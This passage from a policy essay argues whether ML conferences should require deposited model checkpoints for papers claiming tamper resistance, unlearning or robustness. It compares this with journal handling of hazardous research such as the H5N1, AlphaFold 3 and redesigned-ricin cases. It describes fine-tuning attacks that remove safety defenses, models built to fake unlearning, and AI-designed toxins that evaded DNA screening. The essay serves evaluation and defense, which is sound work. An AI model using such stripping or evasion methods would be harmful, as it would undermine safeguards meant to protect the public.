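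The lists also don't show whether any of these deposits contains a defended checkpoint. A team could earn the "available" badge with training code alone if the reviewers and the committee considered that sufficient. Outsiders would then have to rebuild the defended model themselves, which could be expensive for *Lethe* and *EnchTable* because the models are large.

### How well badged artifacts hold up

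Even the highest badge doesn't guarantee that an artifact will be easy to use later. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (2026), by Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson, covers 97 artifacts from two smaller security and privacy conferences, all with results that evaluators had reproduced. The researchers tried to use each artifact without contacting its authors, generally for no more than an hour. They could search the web and ask AI systems for help.

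*Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) describes researchers' attempts to use 97 artifacts. About 12% had disappeared or lacked essential parts, which left 85. Another 23 needed hardware or software that the researchers did not consider widely available. Of the remaining 62, they got 43 running within an hour, fewer than half of the original 97. About a quarter of the original set, 23 artifacts, were easy to use and took less than ten minutes of active work.

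Three artifacts that had passed evaluation were unusable four months later because software they depended on had changed. The one-hour limit is strict, and someone determined to break a well-known defense would spend longer, but researchers who want to test dozens of defenses can't spend a week repairing each one.

*Living Artifacts* (Mirkovic and Balenson, 2026) proposes letting other researchers maintain artifacts on shared computing infrastructure after publication, while the original version stays available. For a defense claim, maintainers could update the software that loads and runs the model, but the weights would have to stay unchanged, or outsiders would be testing a different model.

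## How a checkpoint requirement could work

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to make authors deposit checkpoints with defense papers, or an argument against doing so, although researchers have argued for years about mandatory code release. The rule analyzed below is therefore hypothetical. Its parts come from conferences that already enforce artifact sharing and from proposals for other kinds of evidence.

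A checkpoint requirement would change what most authors do. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), an argument for making published results easier to verify, reports a search of the code repositories linked from accepted papers at five conferences. The search found weights for 882 of 5,290 NeurIPS papers from 2025 (17%) and 532 of 3,339 ICML papers (16%). The totals include theory papers, which have no model to share, and the search missed any weights that authors didn't link from the PDF. The NeurIPS share was 21% in 2024, but the search program failed to download more than twice as many repositories in 2025, which may explain part of the drop.

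### Proposals that stop short of checkpoints

Hicsonmez and colleagues want authors to submit experiment logs, the model's outputs and the evaluation code with each paper. A reviewer would rerun the evaluation code on the outputs and rate how well the materials matched the paper, and the conference would publish the rating. Authors could withhold material if they gave a reason, which reviewers would assess. Hicsonmez and colleagues leave code and weights optional because they think conferences would find it hard to override every reason for keeping them private.

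For a defense paper, these checks would catch a miscalculated score but wouldn't show whether a stronger attack would have succeeded, because the output files cover only the attacks the authors ran.

Some researchers oppose requiring authors to release even their code. Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, argue that rebuilding a method from its description is a better test than rerunning the original program, and that authors who can point to their code may write vaguer papers. Their main example is word2vec, a popular method for turning words into lists of numbers. Researchers used the released code for six years before anyone publicly documented that it didn't do what the paper described. Raff and Farris also complain that conferences adopt sharing policies without evidence that the policies work.

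Their argument has some force against a checkpoint rule when the claim is about a method, since a method that only its inventors can apply isn't much use. It has little force when the claim is that a particular set of weights resists tampering, because nobody can rebuild those exact weights from a description.

Computer vision researchers have tried a less strict approach. PAMI TC's *List of Approved TC Motions*, which records votes by the community behind the CVPR and ICCV conferences, includes a 2024 motion on work without public code, data or pretrained models. Under it, reviewers who want a new paper compared with such work should justify the request if they base their decision on it. A similar rule for defenses would not require anyone to release anything, but authors who kept their model private would lose some influence over later papers.

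### The parts of a rule

A checkpoint requirement should depend on what a paper claims rather than on its topic. It could apply whenever authors list a defense claim among their contributions and support it with experiments. It would not cover theorems without experiments, attacks on other people's models, or a paper on general training methods that mentions robustness in one table. Authors would declare on the submission form whether they make a defense claim, and the area chair could correct the declaration.

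The deposit should contain the defended checkpoint behind the main results and whatever a tester needs to attack it fairly, including a threat model with a measurable attack budget. A claim such as "tamper-resistant for 1,000 steps" means little by itself because a step can process eight short texts or 64 long ones. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares the fine-tuning attacks in earlier work and lists differences in models, data, text length and batch size as obstacles to comparison. Authors should therefore give the attacker's budget in tokens or computing time as well as steps.

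Reviewers can use a checkpoint only if they get it before they decide. USENIX Security required artifacts at submission in 2026 for this reason. If a conference waited until acceptance to collect checkpoints, it would be accepting claims that no reviewer had been able to test, though it would save a lot of uploading because most submissions are rejected. Extra experiments during the authors' reply are a poor substitute for a checkpoint. A 2018 motion on the PAMI TC list strongly encourages CVPR's program chairs to forbid them because authors have so little time.

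As a compromise, a conference could require every author to submit a cryptographic hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The area chair could then request the weights for papers with a realistic chance of acceptance. If the hash of those weights matched the submitted one, reviewers would know the authors hadn't swapped in a better model after submission.

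Public release would be the default. Authors could ask for narrower access if they had a good reason, such as a private base model or a hazard exception, and the conference would choose a form that still allowed the claim to be tested.

The conference could reject a paper without review if its authors left the declaration blank. If they made a defense claim but withheld the checkpoint without an accepted reason, the area chair would first ask them to narrow the claim. The conference would reject the paper only if they refused both to release the checkpoint and to narrow the claim. It would withdraw an acceptance if they promised a public checkpoint and didn't deliver it by the final deadline, as USENIX Security does. The proceedings page could also show whether a checkpoint was public, restricted or unavailable, much like the labels that Hicsonmez and colleagues propose for code.

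### Matching access to the claim

| Claim | Public checkpoint | Gated access | Hosted model | Confidential testing by a committee | Same method on a public base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to hostile inputs | Can test any input attack, including those that use gradients. Cannot prove that no attack works. | Can support the same tests by approved people. Cannot show what others would have found. | Can test real attacks through inputs. Cannot support attacks that need the weights. | Can test the exact model with a few strong attacks. Cannot cover attacks invented later. | Can show whether the method works elsewhere. Cannot test the paper's model. |
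| Unlearning | Can test recovery through prompts, activations and fine-tuning. Cannot prove that the model matches one that never learned the material. | Can support the same tests with less exposure. Cannot rule out a leak. | Can show whether prompts bring out the knowledge. Cannot distinguish removal from suppression. | Can test recovery with secret questions. Cannot let readers repeat the test. | Can show whether the method removes harmless knowledge. Cannot show that the dangerous knowledge is gone. |
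| Tamper resistance | Can test any fine-tuning within the threat model. Cannot show that the method works with other seeds. | Can support the same tests by approved people. Cannot help testers whom the gatekeeper turns away. | Can test only the fine-tuning options that the owner offers. Cannot test unrestricted changes. | Can test fine-tuning up to the committee's budget. Cannot settle claims about larger budgets. | Can show whether the method resists tampering on that base. Cannot test the paper's model. |

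Experiments support the claim that testing unlearning through a hosted model has limits. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to small open models and then tried to remove them, in 45 combinations of model and seed. They also built models that faked unlearning by making the forgotten answers artificially unlikely. In 12 of the 45 combinations, the fake passed every test that relied only on running the model and examining its output probabilities. Hosted models often give testers less information than those tests used.

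Even a public checkpoint isn't enough to fully test an unlearning claim. The best of these tests compared the unlearned model with a copy from before it learned the facts. Real language models usually have no such copy, because they pick up hazardous knowledge during their original training. Yang and Yeung also found that models retrained without the facts differed noticeably from one another, so a single retrained model would not be an exact standard.

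Gated access can take several forms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes programs that let only credentialed researchers download a model, and sandboxes in which people can work with a model without getting the raw weights. A sandbox would be suitable for testing tamper-resistance claims only if it allowed fine-tuning. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that choosing researchers by field may exclude people who would have made unforeseen contributions. This matters for defenses because the person who breaks one may be a student with no record in biosecurity. Authors who control access can also choose who tests their defense, so the conference or an independent repository should control it.

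A hosted model is convenient for the owner and lets testers examine the whole system people use, including any filters. But the owner can change the model, record the attacks or close a tester's account. A conference that accepted hosted access would need the owner to promise to keep one fixed version running for a stated period.

An outside group can test a model without seeing its weights or revealing its test questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, an organization that builds privacy software. They put a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, which is computer hardware that keeps data hidden while processing it, so Anthropic never saw the questions and the institute never saw the weights. After setup, the evaluation took less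 than two hours.

That trial involved asking a model questions, not fine-tuning it. Both parties also had to approve the code before it ran. This would be a drawback for adaptive evaluation, because developers could see an attack in advance and refuse it. Cost is another problem. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) gives a rough scenario estimate of $2 million to $5 million for setting up enclaves for research on social media data. Hicsonmez and colleagues considered a secure server that would run authors' code for any conference, and judged it too expensive and complicated for the near future. Using a few committee members with rented computers and a duty of secrecy, as in USENIX Security's confidential evaluation, would be cheaper but require more trust.

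Showing the method on a public base model requires the least disclosure, but the results may not carry over to other models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested defended models that other researchers had released and retrained seven defenses on three base models. TAR was in both groups. When retrained on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79. It had no effect on the other two base models.

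The released TAR checkpoint did somewhat better in the worst case, with a harmfulness score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But it scored about 18% on a test of knowledge and reasoning, against about 45% for the undefended model, and only eight points of that drop came from failing to follow the answer format. The harmfulness tests measured refusal of harmful requests, so they don't refute TAR's separate claim about biosecurity knowledge. The results show why testers need the released model as well as the recipe, because a reader who saw only the harmfulness scores would miss most of the decline in the model's performance.

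### An example deposit

Take a paper with the virology team's method and its claim of resistance to 1,000 steps, but with a harmless subject, such as chess openings, so that nobody needs a hazard exception. As before, each checkpoint takes up 14 GB. A reasonable deposit would look like this:

| Item | What a tester can do with it | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Defended checkpoint behind the main results | Attack the model in the paper | 14 GB |
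| Two defended checkpoints from other seeds | Look for large differences between training runs | 28 GB |
| Undefended base model | Measure how much the defense adds | 14 GB |
| Code for training, attacks and evaluation | Rerun the tests and change them | Under 0.1 GB |
| Logs and model outputs for every attack, including unsuccessful ones | Check the reported scores and look for selective reporting | About 1 GB |

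The total is about 57 GB, which takes roughly an hour and a quarter to download at 100 megabits per second. If the base model is already public, a link and a hash can replace it, and the total falls to 43 GB. If 200 papers at a conference each deposited 57 GB, the deposits would take up 11.4 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Storage is therefore a small problem except for the biggest models. For a model ten times as large, the four sets of weights alone would take 560 GB.

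A rule that made authors publish the undefended base model could destroy the protection it was meant to test. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defense that leaves a model's normal behavior largely unchanged but trains it to give plausible, wrong answers to hazardous requests if someone strips out its refusals. The defense depends on no undefended copy being public, because an attacker would use that copy. Russinovich avoided this problem by experimenting on models that were already public. A company with a new model could instead give the base to reviewers in confidence.

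Three seeds are enough to expose a very unreliable method, such as one that behaves like RepNoise, but not to establish that a method is reliable. If a fraction q of training runs produces a model that an attacker can break, the chance that at least one of three deposited checkpoints is breakable is

$$1-(1-q)^3$$

The chance that at least one of three checkpoints fails is 87.5% if half of all runs fail, but only 27% if one in ten does. Even if all three pass tests that catch every failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 10% at that level would take 29 checkpoints, which is too many to ask for.

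The conference should also choose the seeds, perhaps by calculating them from the submission number, so that authors can't pick the three best of 20. Authors could still rerun the same seed until they got a good result, because training in a common low-precision number format is not fully repeatable, as Yang and Yeung note. Complete logs would make these reruns harder to hide.

### What a reviewer would need to run

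Training every weight of a 7-billion-weight model with a standard optimizer takes about 112 GB of memory (16 bytes per weight), plus working space, which is more than a single 80 GB graphics processor (GPU) holds. LoRA, a common alternative, fits on one GPU because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Hossain and colleagues found that LoRA attacks were on average almost as damaging as full fine-tuning, with harmfulness scores of 0.81 and 0.82, so a reviewer with one GPU could still run a meaningful test.

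Suppose each of the 1,000 steps uses 32 texts of 512 tokens, for 16.4 million tokens in all. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (1.64 \times 10^7) \approx 6.9 \times 10^{17}$$

A high-end GPU that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish one attack in about 57 minutes. Running five attacks with different data orders on each of the three defended checkpoints would take about 15 GPU-hours, or $45 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Scoring the attacked models would add to this.

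A thorough search costs far more. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on each model, with 40 configurations of each attack, or 360 attempts per model. Doing the same for the four models in the deposit would take 1,440 attempts. At an hour each, that would take one GPU two months and cost about $4,300. A reviewer could reasonably run the $45 check, but the full search would be better left to a committee, or to outsiders after publication.

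Reviewers wouldn't have to write much code, because TamperBench runs a chosen list of attacks on any checkpoint from a single script. But these are standard attacks, and someone would still have to work out how to attack the particular defense.

### Objections to a mandate

Companies might avoid a checkpoint requirement by submitting elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured this, but there is some evidence about where defense papers are published now. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified 1,162 attack and defense papers cited in 16 reviews of the field. In this sample, the four leading security conferences had between 1.95 and 3.5 attack papers for every defense paper, while NeurIPS and ICML had slightly more defense papers than attack papers. Most of the papers appeared before USENIX Security made sharing mandatory, so that rule can't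 explain the difference. The figures suggest that a requirement at NeurIPS and ICML would reach many defense papers, and that it would work better if other machine learning conferences adopted it too.

Companies may also object less to releasing weights than to releasing training code. Hicsonmez and colleagues, drawing on their experience rather than a count, describe a usual compromise in which a company provides the trained weights and the code to run them, sometimes under a binding license, but keeps its training code. This compromise offers little to a company whose most valuable secret is the base model itself.

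Some companies would weaken their claims to avoid the rule, which is partly the intention. A statement that a model withstood 12 named attacks is more useful than an untestable promise that it resists tampering, provided the company doesn't still make that promise in its publicity.

The requirement would burden small groups most. Uploading files takes little computing power, but training two extra checkpoints triples the amount needed to produce the defended model. A conference could let groups with little computing power train the extra seeds on a smaller model. Zhang argues that researchers already hold defenses to a stricter standard than attacks, since an attack has to work only once while a defense has to survive many attacks without making the model less useful. The counts show an imbalance in the literature, but not that strict standards caused it.

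Small groups would also benefit from other people's deposits. Zloczower and colleagues had to train 24 defended checkpoints before they could attack any, and they used only one seed for the defenses. With deposits from the original developers, they could have spent more of that computing time on attacks.

Keeping reviewers and authors anonymous would take care. On Hugging Face, people who want a gated model often have to share their username and email address with its owner, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). A reviewer who did this would no longer be anonymous. Hicsonmez and colleagues rule out license agreements during review for the same reason. The conference could avoid this by storing the files and giving them to reviewers itself.

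Keeping authors anonymous is harder, because a chatbot's answers to a reviewer may include the name of the company that made it, and a private base model could be traced to its owner in other ways. Authors could submit such a model to a separate committee that is allowed to know who they are and reports only its results to the reviewers.

The objection with the most direct evidence is that reviewers lack time. Hicsonmez and colleagues handled 74 submissions as area chairs at four recent computer vision conferences, and 16 came with code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those 16 papers mentioned the code, and both only praised the effort. The sample is small, but it is consistent with reviewing conditions at NeurIPS and ICML. In a test by the same team, five experienced reviewers took about five minutes to check a short evaluation script and 45 minutes to an hour to check a longer one, which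 is still less time than it takes to attack a checkpoint.

A conference could assign one tester per defense paper instead of expecting every reviewer to run the model. It could also accept that most deposits will go untested during review. Outsiders found the faults in TAR after its release, and having the files mattered more for that work than whether a reviewer had opened them.

There is also evidence that compliance could become a formality. At USENIX Security, the number of papers with an "available" badge rose much faster after the mandate than the number with reproduced results. Hicsonmez and colleagues say it is easy to find repositories whose owners have promised code "soon" for more than a year. They also concede that authors can now easily forge logs with AI.

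An automatic check could catch the laziest submissions by confirming that the checkpoint loads, matches its hash, and gets roughly the published scores for both safety and usefulness. Authors could still submit poor logs or a badly written guide. But unlike a carelessly completed checklist, a working checkpoint is useful to an attacker whatever its authors' attitude.

### Narrowing the claim instead

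A conference could avoid most of these drawbacks by letting authors withhold the checkpoint if they limit the claim to what they tested. The virology team might write, "None of our 12 fine-tuning attacks, each of up to 1,000 steps, raised the score above 30%. Nobody outside the company has tested the model." It could no longer write that 1,000 steps of fine-tuning will not restore the knowledge. The conference could require the narrower wording in the abstract, where people who never reach the limitations section would see it.

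This would require few new procedures, since NeurIPS already asks authors to claim no more than their results support. It would also still allow valuable work that a company can't share. But readers wouldn't know whether the 12 attacks were any good. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. The developers may have accurately described the attacks they ran.

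A narrowed claim must also be specific enough for an attack to refute. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for publishing critiques of earlier research, quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on InstaHide, a method for keeping training data private. Carlini complained that its developers called it private without defining the term, so nobody could write a paper that broke it. An area chair should not accept "improves safety against tampering" as a narrower version of the virology claim, because no attack could refute it.

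### Correction after publication

The other alternative is for conferences to keep accepting defense papers much as they do now, but make it easier to correct them later. Schaeffer and colleagues think this is more realistic than reforming review. They point out that NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, that reviewers have only a few weeks, and that finding a deep flaw and proving it matters usually takes much longer.

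The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, now a NeurIPS track, is a step in this direction. In its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, NeurIPS welcomes confirmations, partial replications and failures to reproduce. Authors must first have their study accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), and papers accepted to the track appear in separate proceedings from the main conference's. NeurIPS strongly recommends sharing code but doesn't require it.

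The track covers papers that leading conferences and journals have published since 2025, so a new study of only RepNoise, which appeared at NeurIPS 2024, would be out of scope. A study could be presented in December 2026 only if TMLR accepted it by September 30. Studies of defenses first published at the 2026 conference will have to wait for a later edition of the track, if NeurIPS holds one.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose a broader "Refutations and Critiques" track at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It would accept papers that reproduce a result but show that its assumptions or conclusions are wrong. This suits defense claims because an outsider may reproduce every number in a paper and then break the defense with a better attack. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and about something important, and the original authors could respond. The conference would link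 each critique to its target paper.

Such links could make a real difference. Schaeffer and colleagues give an example in which a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial inputs received 2% as many citations as the paper. They also say that large machine learning conferences generally have no way to attach corrections to published papers. CVPR is at least a partial exception, because the PAMI TC list includes a 2015 motion to publish errata, but only for small errors reported by the original authors.

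Correcting papers after publication has two weaknesses as a replacement for a checkpoint rule. People may rely on a defense for a year or more before anyone refutes it, and a company that releases an open-weight model in that time can't recall it. Critics also need a checkpoint to test, and authors who withhold theirs can dismiss an attack on a rebuilt one. Deposited checkpoints would therefore make critiques more convincing, and would themselves be more useful if there were a better track for critiques.

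Released checkpoints would help correct mistakes by either defenders or critics. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a 2024 paper, proposed a defense against hostile inputs to image classifiers. Another team published a refutation claiming the defense was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues use the case to argue for strict review of critiques, possibly with several rounds of discussion between the critics and their reviewers. They would also invite the original authors to take part in a special role to keep the process fair.

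## How journals have handled research thought too dangerous to share in full

NeurIPS and ICML don't say how they would judge a request to withhold a checkpoint because it is dangerous. Biology journals have more experience with such questions. Science and Nature held back two bird flu papers in 2011 and published them in full the next year. In 2024 Nature published a paper on an AI model without its code, which the developers released about six months later. In 2025 Science accepted a paper whose most sensitive data and code are available only to people a committee approves.

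### Two bird flu papers

By the autumn of 2011, two teams had submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted to Nature. Both teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Until then, scientists hadn't known whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals in this way.

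The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to assess both manuscripts. The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the main findings without the experimental details, and its members called this advice unprecedented in the life sciences. They explained their reasoning in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They acknowledged that the risk was hard to assess because it depended on the intentions and abilities of people who might want to do harm, but they considered the possible harm unusually large. They also credited the research teams, peer reviewers, journals and government with recognizing the danger before publication.

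The advice was not binding. The health department agreed with it and passed it on to the authors and editors, according to the US National Institutes of Health's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The government also began working on a way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as health officials who could watch for the same mutations in wild viruses. Fouchier's team disagreed with the advice but sent Science a shortened version, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. Both journals were willing to leave out the details only if scientists who needed them could still get them.

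In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting of 22 people, including the researchers and a representative of Nature, who read the full and redacted papers under tight security. Redaction would have required someone to decide who qualified for access to the full details, run the system, and keep the details confidential after sending them to laboratories around the world. The participants concluded that nobody could set this up in time.

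The participants also doubted that redaction would hide much. The methods weren't new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, and one team had already described its study at a conference the previous September. The participants preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

CIDRAP's *Nature calls for publishing full H5N1 studies, pending safety review* (2012) summarizes an editorial in which Nature's editors took the same view. They dismissed the biosecurity objections as "too general and hypothetical to justify obstructing publication". The editors had an obvious interest in publishing, but they also had new data from the WHO meeting showing that some wild bird flu viruses already carried some of the mutations, which made the information more urgent for health officials.

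The US board met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts. Its members questioned the authors, saw unpublished data on the virus's spread, and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once some scientific points were clarified.

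The majority thought that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that the papers therefore offered little immediate help to an attacker. The minority concluded from Fouchier's paper that his viruses seemed to be both. The two sides disagreed about what the experiments had found as well as how much risk to accept. Outsiders couldn't tell which side was right because they had seen neither the manuscripts nor the secret evidence.

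In April the US government accepted the board's advice, as NIH director Collins announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012). The Dutch government was still reviewing Fouchier's work separately. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June. *Research on potential of bird flu virus to spread between humans* (Kmietowicz, 2012) quotes a Nature editorial that drew the lesson "where there is a benefit to public health or science, publish!"

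The board was more cautious. It expected researchers to soon produce findings too dangerous to publish widely but too useful to keep from everyone, and it urged the government to build a system of controlled access before then. It also thought researchers and their institutions should identify such problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready.

A conference that grants hazard exceptions could easily repeat the mistake of December 2011. The board recommended redaction on the assumption that someone could set up gated access to the removed details, and the journals spent months finding out that nobody could. If a conference tells authors to use gated access, a system for it needs to exist already.

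### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, an AI model from Google DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. When Nature published the paper on May 8, 2024, the developers provided pseudocode, a written outline of the algorithms, but no working code or weights. Scientists could run the model through a website, at first for up to ten predictions a day and only with a fixed list of small molecules.

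Even the peer reviewers of the AlphaFold 3 paper didn't get its code. Roland Dunbrack, one of the reviewers, asked for it repeatedly without success, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). GEN reported in *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* that he told the editors it would be a mistake to publish the paper without code, and that they did not let him review the revised version.

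Wankowicz, Beltrao, Dunbrack and seven other scientists then protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They complained that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that even then nobody could be sure it matched the original. They added that the website didn't accept new drug-like molecules, so outsiders couldn't test one of the paper's central claims. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May.

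Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor-in-chief, answered that the journal considers many factors when deciding about data and code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". She said that in such cases it works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode. She was describing these decisions in general and did not identify any danger from AlphaFold 3.

DeepMind had just published an assessment that suggested otherwise. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) describe an internal ethics and safety review and consultations with more than 50 outside experts. They concluded that the company could safely release the model because it did not materially increase risk compared with structure prediction tools that were already available. The company was launching the website at the time, so this conclusion may not have covered public weights.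 But soon after the protest letter appeared, the developers announced that they would release the weights to academics within six months, which they probably would not have done if they had thought the weights were seriously dangerous.

The commercial reason is much better supported. DeepMind initially defended the website as a balance between researchers' access and its own commercial interests, according to a Nature news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs was using the model to look for new drugs, and the website's terms ruled out commercial use.

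As a further reason, Nature's editors wrote in an editorial that private companies pay for most of the world's research, that much of it never reaches a journal, and that they wanted to work with companies to bring more of it into peer review. That is a reasonable argument for flexibility, but it doesn't concern hazards. Several scientists told GEN that Nature was setting a lower standard for companies than for universities. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, published by the biochemists' society ASBMB, suggests that DeepMind should have posted the work as a preprint or blog post until it was ready to release everything needed to reproduce the results.

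DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 3 in November 2024, as Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) announced in *Addendum*, published in Nature. It does not publish the weights openly, so scientists have to request them for non-commercial use, and the company grants access at its "sole discretion", according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* page. This may be only an inconvenience for a structure prediction model, but for a defended language model it would let the company choose who tests the defense.

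Nature did not publish a finding about the hazard, so readers can't tell how much weight its editors gave to biosecurity. Authors who ask a conference for an exception should have to say whether they are protecting the public, a product, or both, because the two reasons call for different evidence. Neither reason clearly explains why Dunbrack couldn't have examined the code in confidence.

### Redesigned toxins behind a permanent gate

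In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker of the University of Washington used AI protein design tools to write new genetic sequences for the toxin ricin, to test whether companies that make DNA to order would notice. Most of these companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, but nearly all of the potentially harmful redesigned sequences got through at the four companies they tried, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The White House official then responsible for biosecurity saw the paper at a workshop and warned them that they probably shouldn't distribute it.

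The researchers followed the practice of computer security and kept the weakness secret until others could fix it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz's account of the project, describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and officials to improve the screening software. Companies around the world have since adopted the improvements. Science published the paper in October 2025.

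The paper's methods could still help someone design sequences that evade even the improved software. The researchers asked government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts what to publish. Some wanted everything public so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted to withhold material.

The researchers settled on gated access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by hazard. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and purpose, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign agreements that include a confidentiality clause. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS had to close. The researchers provided an endowment to fund the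 arrangement indefinitely.

Horvitz believes that no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access of this kind before. The system settles most of the questions that the 2012 WHO meeting could not, including who controls access and who pays for it. A separate organization also decides on each applicant, which is not the case under DeepMind's terms for the AlphaFold 3 weights. Microsoft's account doesn't include how many people have applied or how many the committee has refused, so it is hard to judge how well the system works for critics.

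The case resembles a defense paper because outsiders need the redesigned sequences to check the researchers' claim that their improved screening catches more redesigned toxins. The tiers let approved scientists check this without making the sequences public. But the team had about two years to arrange this access, while a conference usually decides within a few months.

### A model trained without human viruses

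Evo 2 is an AI model trained on DNA from all domains of life. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data to reduce the risk of misuse, as Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* explains, but they did not withhold the model. They released the training data, the code for training and running the model, and the weights, according to *AI can now model and design the genetic code* by Arc Institute, which led the project.

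Someone with the model's weights and the missing data can restore at least part of what the developers left out. Researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on genetic sequences from viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting other such sequences that it hadn't seen. It also did better than the original model at predicting variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Neither result shows that the model can design a dangerous virus.

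The developers had released everything a tester needed, so the researchers could fine-tune the actual model and measure the change. People who rely on data filtering now have a better idea of its limits. But anyone with harmful intentions can also download the weights, and Arc Institute can't take them back.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to treat certain infectious disease data like sensitive health records. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) instead proposes tiers of access to the tools, with checks on who the users are. Managed access would also allow some oversight of what users do with a tool. Neither proposal covers how a journal should handle a particular paper.

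### A journal rule on code and reviewers

PLOS Biology has adopted a rule that would have helped Dunbrack. In *Formalizing our commitment to code sharing*, its editors require authors to make any code behind their results public on publication, unless they have an acceptable exemption. Authors must make the code available to editors and reviewers from submission.

This separates what the public may have from what reviewers may see, two questions that Nature treated as one in its handling of AlphaFold 3. A conference could apply the same principle to checkpoints by granting an exception from public release but still requiring authors to let someone test the model. Security conferences' rules on sensitive artifacts already partly do this.

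PLOS Biology has not changed how it reviews papers. Its editors expect reviewers to examine code mainly when it is a crucial part of the manuscript.

### How a defense paper differs

In the bird flu case, publishing the methods was dangerous mainly if Fouchier's team really had made a lethal virus that spread through the air. By contrast, releasing a checkpoint that is claimed to be tamper-resistant is dangerous mainly if the claim is false, because a checkpoint that works as claimed gives nothing useful to an attacker within the threat model.

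A team that asks to withhold its checkpoint because someone might recover the hazardous knowledge is therefore expressing some doubt about its own defense. That doubt may be reasonable; for example, the virology team promised resistance to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and might worry about an attacker who runs 50,000. An unlearning team that claims protection only against people who use an API can keep the weights private without contradicting itself. But in each case the team should name the attackers it fears and should not describe the model as safe against them.

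Redaction also weakens a defense paper more than it would have weakened the bird flu papers. Health officials could still have learned from those papers, with the methods removed, that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. Readers would have had to trust the experiments, but two teams had reached similar results by different methods, and the board had read both manuscripts in full. When a tamper-resistance paper is published without its checkpoint, readers have only the authors' own attacks as evidence that the defense works.

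Journals can't recall a published method any more than a developer can recall a checkpoint, but a method usually takes more work to use. Someone who wanted to repeat the bird flu experiments needed a suitable laboratory, samples of the virus and considerable skill. A checkpoint the size of the virology team's takes only minutes to download, and the copy works as well as the original. An attacker who fine-tuned it to recover advice on viruses would still need a laboratory to act on that advice, but the laboratory work would be the only remaining obstacle, since fine-tuning is cheap and widely understood.

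Withholding too much is therefore easier to correct than releasing too much. The journals could correct an overcautious decision in 2012 by publishing the papers several months late, and DeepMind could correct one in 2024 by releasing its code, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous checkpoint. This is a good reason to start with a small group of testers and widen access later, but a poor reason to withhold the checkpoint from everyone, because then nobody learns whether wider access would be safe.

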